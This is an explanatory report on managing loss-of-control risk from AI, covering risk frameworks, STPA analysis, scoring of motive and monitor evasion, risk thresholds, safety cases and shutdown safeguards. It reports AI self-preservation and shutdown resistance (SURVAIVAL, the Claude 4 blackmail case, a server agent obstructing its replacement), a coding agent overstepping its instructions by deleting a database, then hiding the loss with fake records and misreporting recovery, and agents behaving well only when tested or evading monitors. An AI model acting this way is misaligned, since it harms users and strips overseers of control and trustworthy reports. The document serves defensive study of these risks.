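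*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has six stages. They are close to ISO's, except that setting thresholds is a separate stage. Loss of control is among the dangers with red lines. Developers sort models into a green zone (release with ordinary precautions), a yellow zone (release only with extra safeguards and authorisation) and a red zone (restrict or suspend). Zones are easier to explain to a board than paired indicators, but engineers cannot work out from a zone alone how well a safeguard must work.

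The laboratory's first assessment using the framework, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), put every tested model in the green or yellow zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none had crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026, in a paper of the same title, and examined risks including strategic deception and self-replication.

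Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for models that anyone can download. They found no substantial evidence that releasing a model this way makes loss of control more likely, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission fits poorly with their own point that a developer cannot take back a released model, which would make it harder to recover from a loss of control.

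### Looking for failures in the chain of command

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed, because the parts can send one another the wrong commands or information. Safety engineers developed a theory of such accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. Its method for finding hazards is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses both to study systems that contain AI.

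An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the chain of command, showing who gives orders, how the orders reach the system, and how reports come back. For each order, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it unnecessarily or at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or ended too soon. Finally, the analyst traces why each of these problems could occur.

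Barrett and colleagues work through the imaginary case of an intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb threats. Staff choose the terms it should look for and check samples of its decisions. The analysis finds ways to miss a threat in every part of the loop:

- Staff depend on the agent so heavily that they leave its mistakes uncorrected.
- A new instruction waits for approval while the people making threats change how they write.
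- The agent behaves well only on the samples that it expects staff to check.
- The agent discovers better signs of a threat than the chosen terms. Staff see it ignoring their terms, order it to comply, and make its detection worse.

The last case is the most instructive because the agent is right and the staff are wrong. It is an office version of the off-switch game's problem of fallible humans. The staff need to better understand what the agent is doing, and making the agent more obedient would not help.

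Barrett and colleagues also use the work of Nancy Leveson, who developed the method, to explain how control decays. When nothing has gone wrong for a while, people relax rules and skip checks, and their understanding of the system goes out of date. Several weaknesses build up until some event exposes them together. Leveson advises fixing whatever allowed the weaknesses to build up, as well as dealing with the event that exposed them.

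STPA produces a list of possible failures, not a probability, and Barrett and colleagues do not claim the list will be complete. Their detailed analysis covers one group of people controlling one system and leaves out agents that work together, so it would not include the message board at the centre of the July attack. But an analyst who drew OpenAI's chain of command would have seen that no monitors were sending reports, because the company was not running them on those tests.

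### Scoring motive, capability and evasion together

STPA examines the organisation around a model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, examine the model. They borrow from theories of crime, which explain harmful acts by a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control, all present at once. Their score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

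loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

Multiplying a model's scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gives a total of 0.12. If its evasion score, the 0.5, fell to zero, the total would also be zero, however capable the model was. Averaging the scores would still give 0.33, which implies a danger that, on this theory, does not exist.

Huang and colleagues divide the three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, deception and skill at cyberattacks, and measure them with 29 tasks. The 13 models they tested had overall scores between 0.06 and 0.17. Models were generally good at recognising their situation (0.71 on average) but scored much lower for their tendency to sabotage controls (0.21) or hide their abilities (0.18). The ranking depended on more than capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini was more prone to evade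 monitoring and failed more often in simulations.

Those simulations tested whether the score predicts how often a model fails. The researchers built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. A model failed a case if it achieved the harmful aim and an older model, GPT-4.1, reviewed the record without noticing. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in failure rate.

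The scores also helped the researchers target retraining. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases. Retraining it on the motives where it had scored badly cut this to 25%. Retraining it on all five motives cut failures by the same amount but weakened its general ability more. When the researchers also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect, failures fell to 22%.

This is a promising way to combine scattered warning signs, but the evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.84 suggests. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and several of the models belong to the same family. Each scenario was built from the same aspects as the score, so some agreement between them was likely. In at least one scenario, the agent's instructions told it to secretly keep dangerous software, so failing partly meant obeying a bad order. No one knows what score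 would be dangerous in real use.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that there is no risk unless all of them are present. A pure malfunction involves no misaligned motive, so it scores zero. The July agents seldom tried to hide from people, but they went unnoticed for days because nobody was looking. A low evasion score is therefore reassuring only where the monitoring works, which has to be examined using STPA.

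### Replacing an agent that runs a company's servers

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how these methods fit together. A payroll company uses an AI agent to run its servers. The agent installs updates, restarts failed machines and makes backups. The company plans to replace this agent with a newer one on 1 June.

The board accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's interference will leave staff without control of the servers for more than four hours.

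**Identifying.** The head of infrastructure owns this risk. With the security team, they go through the orders that people will give (hand over the work, stop, give up access) and ask the STPA questions about each. Stopping the old agent too early could leave nobody running the payroll. Cancelling only some of its access could leave it able to act. They enter four hazards in the risk register:

| Hazard | Indicator | Trigger | Safeguard | Responsible |
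|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obstructs its replacement | Share of rehearsals in which it does so | More than 1% | Staff can cut off its access | Head of infrastructure |
| It keeps access afterwards | Accounts that nobody can explain | Any | Staff cancel and reissue all passwords | Head of security |
| The new agent cannot do the work | Share of tasks it gets right in a trial | Below 99% | The old agent stays in service longer | Project manager |
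| Staff cannot manage without an agent | Time to restore a server by hand | Over two hours | Monthly practice | Operations manager |

**Analysing.** The security team copies the servers, fills them with false payroll data and rehearses the replacement 200 times. The agent obstructs it in four rehearsals, or 2%, which is above the trigger. In separate drills, staff regain control within four hours 90% of the time. The chance of the outcome that the board wants to avoid is:

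share of replacements obstructed × share of obstructions that staff fail to stop = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

**Evaluating.** The chief risk officer compares this 2 in 1,000 with the board's limit of 1 in 1,000 and tells the head of infrastructure that the replacement cannot go ahead as planned. By the same formula, staff would have to stop 95% of attempts to meet the limit at a 2% rate of obstruction, and 99% at a 10% rate. The trigger was 1% because that is the highest rate at which stopping 90% is enough.

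**Treating.** The head of infrastructure removes the agent's permission to create accounts and gives staff a way to switch it off from a separate system. These steps follow two of the ten principles for managing agents that Bengio and colleagues set out alongside the Singapore Consensus: give an agent only the access it needs, and make sure people can interrupt it. In new drills, staff stop 97% of attempts, which lowers the risk to 0.6 in 1,000. The chief risk officer approves the replacement.

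**Monitoring.** For a month after 1 June, the head of security looks for unexplained accounts every day and can take the servers offline after finding one. An internal auditor checks that the drills took place and reports to the board. The company also adds the new agent to the register, since it will one day have to replace that agent too.

### Where the method strains

The numbers in this calculation are hard to estimate. Four obstructions in 200 rehearsals are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, the improved safeguards would leave a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, which is over the limit. To be 95% confident that staff stop at least 95% of attempts, the company would need 59 drills in a row without a failure. To be equally confident that they stop at least 99%, it would need 299.

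Nobody can collect accident statistics on an irreversible loss of control over AI. Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that have hardly ever happened, but they can use the failure rates of pumps and valves, which break often enough to count. AI has few such records, and its dangers change as it improves. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. Experts therefore have to estimate many of the probabilities using their own judgement.

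Pumps also work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model that recognises a test may not. Suppose the server agent recognises half of its rehearsals and always cooperates in those. Its real rate of obstruction would then be 4%, not the measured 2%, and the replacement would exceed the board's limit again. Campos and colleagues want tests that estimate the most a model could do, and testers can approach this by trying hard to bring out its abilities. The upper limit of how readily a model would misbehave is harder to find, because it depends on situations testers may not have thought of.

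New models also arrive faster than people can review them. By the time Huang and colleagues published their results in November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released successors to the models tested. Campos and colleagues propose saving time by predicting a model's abilities before training, from how performance has grown with computing power. Tse and colleagues would repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, design, tools or form of release. Both ideas help, but they work best for the developer, who knows what has changed.

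Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for agents is spread among developers, cloud providers and the firms that use the agents, and that none of them can make an agent safe alone. If 200 rehearsals take six weeks and the developer updates the model every month, the payroll company will never have results for the version it is running. It could ask the developer to leave its version unchanged until the replacement is over, but it would then miss any security fixes released in the meantime.

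## How can a limit be set on a harm that cannot be undone?

A payroll company's board could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of its servers for more than four hours, because the company would survive. If the limit proved too loose, the board could tighten it afterwards. People could not correct the limit after an unrecoverable loss of control of advanced AI, so they have to get it right before the first failure.

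A *risk threshold* is the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of permanently losing control of a model. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended company without help, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Testers can check now whether a model has that ability, but they cannot directly observe the probability of a harm.

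### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer first sets a limit on risk. It then estimates how risk grows with a model's capabilities and puts the capability threshold where the estimated risk reaches that limit. For everyday decisions, it relies mainly on the capability threshold.

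Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Experts put the yearly risk from an agent at 1 in 100,000 if it can complete half of a simulated break-in, 1 in 10,000 if it can complete 80%, and 1 in 1,000 if it can complete all of it. The capability threshold is then 80%, so an agent that scores 85% needs stronger safeguards before the developer may use it.

Without the first step, nobody could say why the threshold should be 80% and not 60%. But Koessler and colleagues don't want developers to rely directly on risk estimates yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. Any error in the estimates also makes the capability threshold wrong. If the experts' estimates are ten times too low, an agent at the threshold poses ten times the permitted risk. Still, other people can check a written estimate.

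### Can anyone estimate the risk?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to quantify the risk. It uses step-by-step expert estimates of the kind that Campos and colleagues proposed, and compares them with an estimate of the risk without AI. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws many combinations of values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible harm.

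A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of them. Nine security experts who assessed one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step in the attack would succeed. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

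Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply Koessler's proposal to the thresholds that leading companies have published. They calculate expected harm for each type of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range spans a factor of ten before they add any assumptions about AI. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

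An unrecoverable loss of control over AI is harder to estimate than either, because there are no past cases and no equivalent risk without AI to use as a baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also points out that methods from nuclear engineering assume people can list most of the ways a system might fail. Most current models of AI risk also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an AI must complete three steps to escape, and each has a 10% chance of success. The chance of escape is 1 in 1,000 if the steps are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if all three depend on the same underlying skill.

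*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure, so estimates made just after the July attack may have been too high. Some researchers therefore look for methods that need no probabilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one for finding dangers that build up through ordinary variations in how people work, even when no single control fails. It can find a hazard that a list of steps would miss, but it cannot show whether a developer is within a numerical limit.

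### How small risks add up

A risk that looks small for one developer in one year may be large for everyone over a century. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an unrecoverable loss of control. Using the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance over a century is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If five independent developers each run this risk, there are 500 developer-years:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

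This calculation assumes that the risk never changes, that all five developers operate for the whole century, and that their failures are independent. If they used the same methods and could only fail together, the total would be 9.5% again. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff.

The same formula can divide an overall limit among developers. If society accepted a 1% chance over the century, five independent developers could each run a risk of about 1 in 50,000 a year, or 1 in 500,000 if there were fifty of them. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total that society will accept from AI systems, so a company must consider the other developers to work out its fair share.

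Many developers instead consider *marginal risk*, which is how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth could be 6.7 times as risky as the original baseline. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but requires them to be at least as safe, which prevents this drift.

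### What do nuclear power and aviation accept?

Both industries set numerical limits, and Russell wants AI developers to meet a comparable standard. The first two rows below use figures from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and the third comes from an interview with Russell in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025).

| Field | Harm | Limit |
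|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| AI, as Russell proposes | Human extinction | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year |

The rows use different units, so ranking them by their numbers would be a mistake. A limit of one failure per billion flight hours means one failure in about 114,000 years for a single plane flying continuously. A fleet flying 100 million hours a year would reach that limit with one such failure every ten years.

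Russell takes one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, and argues that the limit for extinction must be 10 to 100 times stricter. If anything, this limit is generous to AI developers, because extinction would be far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown.

Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That ratio implies a current risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. According to the interview, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm at 10%, and Amodei put it at 25%. Such estimates are weak evidence, so Russell's ratio is not a measurement. But even if the true risk were a thousand times lower than he implies, it would still be at least 100 times his limit.

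OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts at the AI Action Summit saw difficulties in setting limits for AI like those in older industries, because AI has many uses, it keeps changing and there is little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. That is a fair reason to start work on limits for AI now, but it does not make the resulting numbers reliable.

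Someone also has to choose the limit. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration chooses it for aircraft, rather than the companies that build or fly them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has not settled "How safe is safe enough?" for AI, and that this has let AI's promoters use the logic of an arms race instead. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set risk thresholds. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

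### Why trial and error fails

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. After an unrecoverable loss of control over AI, people might understand their mistake but have no way to use the lesson.

A clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of disaster were 26% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one. Also, anyone still in control will have had no unrecoverable loss so far, whether they were careful or lucky.

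People can learn from smaller failures, as OpenAI did when it improved its monitoring after July. But they can apply those lessons to a larger failure only if the two are alike, and the July agents seldom tried to hide from humans.

### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there later, but building the dam destroys the original valley for good. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Henry showed that someone who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

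The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system that nobody can withdraw. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and releasing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −80 if it is not. Researchers could find out whether it is safe by waiting a year, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 8.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 | 1 |
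| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 8 | 7.2 |
| Release now, if people could withdraw an unsafe system after a loss of 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |

Waiting is better than releasing the system at once, though releasing it at once looks worthwhile if the only alternative is never to release it. If people could withdraw the system, releasing it now would be best. The advantage of waiting also depends on the year of research revealing something. If it revealed nothing, releasing immediately would be worth 1 and waiting would be worth nothing, so a pause without safety research has little benefit.

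Delay also does harm, some of it irreversible. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a one-year pause would mean losing a million people it could have saved. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the pause would be expected to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a pause would achieve it. If only the careful developers paused, the pause might raise the risk by letting a careless one get ahead.

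Another objection is that tiny invented probabilities can justify anything. A one in a trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, and assuming more future people makes that number larger. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A critic could just as easily invent a one in a trillion chance that caution causes extinction by delaying an AI that would have stopped a plague.

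This is a good objection to precaution based only on the possibility of disaster. It has less force against AI risk, because the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5%, and experiments and incidents provide evidence about some of the steps that could lead to disaster. A sensible test is whether someone can describe how the disaster would happen and what evidence would lower their estimate of its probability.

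The EU Code, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, gives the precautionary principle a limited role, applying it particularly where data are too poor for a complete assessment. It also requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers have missed and safeguards that stop working. In the earlier example, a developer might create this margin by setting its capability threshold at 70% instead of 80%.

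### How could a developer show that it meets a limit?

A developer could use a safety case, as OpenAI did before its September breach. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper criticises one AI example for presenting evidence and claiming that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

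AI safety cases commonly use three kinds of argument, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists as inability, control and alignment. Suppose a developer claims that, for the next year, an agent will always stop within a minute of its operator ordering it to.

| Argument | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: it cannot interfere with the off switch | Records show that it has no access to the machine running the switch | Someone later gives it access |
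| Control: staff would stop it if it tried | Staff succeeded in 300 drills | A real attempt might look different |
| Alignment: it would not try | It obeyed 3,000 test orders | It may have recognised the tests |

If any one of these three arguments is enough to support the claim, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million. But the arguments may not be independent, because an agent that could defeat one protection might be able to defeat the others too. If the claim instead requires all ten parts of a single argument to be true, and each part is independently 99% certain, confidence in the whole is only about 90%.

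The wording of the claim also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on ShutdownMod would support a claim that it obeys direct orders, but its results on SURVAIVAL contradict any claim that it never protects itself.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers write safety cases too late. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. A case assembled just before release can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve what the company has already decided to do. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the July attack, objected that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

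### From clean tests to a very low probability

Tests can rule out common failures much more easily than rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester thinks a model is equally likely to misbehave in 1% of tests or in 0.5%. After 520 tests with no misbehavior, the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

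Such tests cannot come close to showing that an agent meets Russell's limit. Suppose an agent has a million opportunities a year to cause an unrecoverable loss of control. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100 million, the chance at each opportunity must be below 1 in 100 trillion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 trillion independent tests without a failure.

Better tests help more than extra ones. Kaur calculates that if a test would catch 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flag only 10% of safe ones, one clean result gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark used to detect a failure rate of 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, and no known test identifies which systems would cause an unrecoverable loss of control.

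All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a misaligned AI that misbehaves at random in 1% of tests. If the odds of misalignment start at 50:50, a thousand clean tests bring them below 1 in 20,000. But if the AI recognises every test and behaves well, the tests leave the odds at 50:50. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) also cautions that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

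A developer therefore cannot show by testing alone that it meets a limit like Russell's. The developer would need to show that the agent lacks some ability or access that every route to disaster requires, and keep checking that this is still true.

### Red lines

A fixed prohibition, or *red line*, avoids the question of how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. The red lines in the Shanghai framework depend on what a model can do, whereas many other proposals prohibit specific behaviour.

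Russell proposed such rules to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He wanted a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also wanted regulators to recall systems that break the rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He did not think developers should be excused if they said such behaviour was too hard to prevent.

A rule against breaking into other computers can help prevent irreversible harm, because a system might break the rule while people can still shut it down. Investigators can also establish that a break-in happened without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. However, a kill switch would not have helped against the July attack while nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

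The rule also needs careful wording. ExploitGym required agents to break into programs inside a sandbox, and developers have good reasons to test that skill. A ban would have to distinguish permitted targets from real companies' systems. A developer that must show in advance that its model will never break the rule faces the same problem of proving a very low probability.

In October 2025 Russell signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would stop developers before they built a system capable of causing the harm, so it would not depend on detecting a dangerous system in time. But scientists would still have to decide what evidence was good enough to lift the ban.

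Red lines and risk thresholds can work together. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal by Chloé Touzet and colleagues to demand guarantees against unacceptable events and use probabilities for other risks. For example, a regulator could forbid any agent to copy itself outside its developer's computers, and set a numerical limit on how often agents may cause outages that engineers can repair.

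## Which safeguards fit a system that may resist shutdown?

Most safety devices are used on machines that do not resist them. A lift's emergency brake has to cope with wear and gravity, but not with attempts by the lift to disable it. An AI agent might interfere with its own off switch, so people need safeguards that do not rely on its cooperation. Some take a few minutes to apply before the agent starts work, while others, used only after people have lost control, could leave a country without electricity.

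### Granting only what the task needs

Stix and colleagues start with what people can decide. Researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, or on how much of each would be dangerous. But whoever deploys a system can choose where it works, what it does there, its affordances (its means of affecting the world) and its permissions (its authority to use them).

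An AI system's *deployment context* is the environment it works in and the job it does there. A system that transcribes old documents for an army works in the same environment as one that helps select targets, but only the second use is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

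The deployer then considers each affordance and permission, asks whether the task requires it, and works out everything the agent could do with it. An agent may be able to open a social media site, for example, but have no authority to post there. If the agent may resist people's wishes, telling it to respect such a limit may not be enough. The user whose database a coding agent deleted had told it to change nothing, but the agent still had access that let it delete the data. Removing that access would have prevented the deletion even if the agent ignored the instruction.

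Stix and colleagues apply the method to an agent that summarises and answers a person's email. The table lists limits they suggest and the drawback of each for the user.

| Proposed access | Danger | Limit | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | The agent can act far beyond the mailbox | Remove it | The agent cannot look anything up |
| Deleting emails | The user cannot get them back | Let it archive them instead | Almost nothing |
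| All the user's files | It attaches a confidential file | One folder that only the user can fill | Time spent choosing files |
| All past emails | It reveals them to other people | Only the current conversation | Answers that draw on earlier ones |
| Calendar details | It reveals private appointments | Only free and busy times | Advice on which meetings could move |
| Sending emails | A harmful message goes out unseen | The user approves each one | Time spent checking |

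Requiring the user's approval is probably the most burdensome safeguard. If the agent writes 40 emails a day and each takes 15 seconds to check (both numbers are invented), the user spends ten minutes a day checking them. That is worthwhile if the agent saves an hour and the user actually reads the messages.

These limits would also have hindered the blackmail in the 2025 experiment with Claude 4. An agent that saw one conversation at a time might never have connected the planned shutdown with the supervisor's affair, and a person would have had to approve the threat before the agent could send it.

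None of the limits in the table would prevent an agent that summarises email from leaving out a message about its own replacement, though, because the user can't take away the job of summarising. Stix and colleagues also leave attackers out of the example, although a stranger could send the agent an email containing false instructions. They would repeat the exercise whenever someone installs a more capable model or starts using the mailbox for more confidential matters.

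### Giving an agent less reason to resist

Limited access makes it harder for an agent to prevent its shutdown, and other measures give it less to gain by trying. Russell's assistance games are the most ambitious of these other measures, but developers do not build the leading models that way. Zhang and colleagues tested several simpler ones in SURVAIVAL.

The best-supported safeguard is to restrict an agent instead of deleting it. This halved the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the desired outcome. The restricted agent kept its configuration and data. A company could do something similar by storing an old agent and cancelling all its access. It would have to secure the stored copy and keep its promise not to delete it. If restricted agents usually ended up deleted, a later agent that learned this would have the same reason to resist as one facing deletion.

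A working replacement helps when an agent resists for the sake of its task. The coffee robot described earlier could raise its expected score from 0.95 to 0.99 by disabling its off switch. Suppose that it now scores the point whoever delivers the coffee, and that a second robot would succeed 90% of the time if somebody switched off the first. Leaving the switch alone is then worth:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995

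This is more than 0.99, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The second robot would make no difference if the first scored only for its own deliveries. SURVAIVAL's results fit this reasoning, since agents blocked the outcome less often when the work was likely to succeed without them.

Operators should also take the even easier step of telling an agent that shutdown comes before its task, but Grok 4's behaviour in Palisade's maths test shows why they shouldn't rely on that instruction alone.

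Making shutdown the default has a more mixed record. For example, an agent's access might expire every evening unless a person renews it, so the agent could not stay on just by delaying. In SURVAIVAL, scheduling the desired step in advance made agents less likely to prevent it but more likely to interfere directly, such as by cancelling the scheduled job. Zhang and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see and reverse any interference. This default also suits an email agent better than one that runs a hospital's ventilation, where forgetting to renew access could do more harm than slight resistance to shutdown.

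These SURVIVAL results come from 12 scenarios with the same basic plot, and the effects differed between models. A company would therefore have to test each measure on the model it plans to use.

Zhang and colleagues also propose, but did not test, keeping records that the agent cannot alter and never relying on its assessment of itself. Their results give good reasons for both measures. When agents had to evaluate themselves or advise on whether to keep them, 65% of self-preservation cases involved covert behaviour, such as a biased recommendation. Checks on which tools the agent had used caught only about a quarter of these cases, because submitting a biased report uses the same tool as submitting an honest one. The records therefore need to include what the agent submitted, and someone else, preferably a person, should do the evaluation, since models sometimes protect one another.

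Records probably won't deter an agent, however. Telling agents that someone would review their decision had no significant effect on how often they blocked the outcome. Records are useful because they let people discover what happened and undo it.

### Early warning

People also need a way to monitor an agent while it works, so that they can step in before a small failure grows. They then have to decide which observations should worry them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows a method from intelligence agencies for making that decision.

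During the Cold War, American analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving troops or massing tanks near a border. Each item on such a list is an *indicator*, and evidence that it is happening, such as a photograph of the tanks, is an *indication*. Analysts use the list to decide where to look, and officials can use it to agree beforehand on what to do if several items appear. Otherwise, they might explain away each piece of evidence as it arrives.

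Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for loss of control:

- *Scheming*: secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate.
- *Manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- *Deception*: systematically giving people false beliefs.
- *Self-preservation*, including resistance to correction.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, data or human help beyond what people have allowed.
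- *Goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation.
- *Drift*: gradually behaving worse after release.

They count the deleted database as a sign of deception because the coding agent created over 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. It also wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

Their scale of warning levels runs from 0 (nothing unusual) to 5 (control has failed and corrections no longer work). At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers repeated patterns or two indicators together. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

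The July attack, which came five months after the scale was published, is hard to classify on it. The attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but agents also acquired resources without permission, concealed what they had done and harmed a real company, which suggests Level 4. A government that tied emergency powers to Level 4 would first have to decide how to classify such cases.

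Counting indicators that appear together is still a sound idea because it reduces false alarms. In an invented example, one agent in 1,000 is trying to escape control, and a warning sign appears in 90% of such agents and 2% of ordinary ones. Of every 1,000 agents, about 21 will show the sign, so an alarm will be right only about 4% of the time. If people wait for two independent signs, each this accurate, an alarm will be right about two times in three, but they will miss 19% of the dangerous agents instead of 10%. Real signs may not be independent, since one broken tool could produce both.

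Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control could happen in a way nobody has listed. They also warn that systems may be in use everywhere by the time they reach Level 4, and may act faster than people can respond. Countries with few auditors would probably be the last to notice. In one of their examples, an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid learns to maximise delivery speed and neglects the people who are hardest to reach. Its managers could see excellent figures for a long time despite this neglect.

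### Containing a system that people no longer control

A warning is of little use unless somebody has decided who will act on it. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI industry's safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write down how staff should escalate a problem and practise doing it. Such a procedure might have brought OpenAI's alert in late June to someone with the authority to stop the test. The report also recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect employees who disclose risks.

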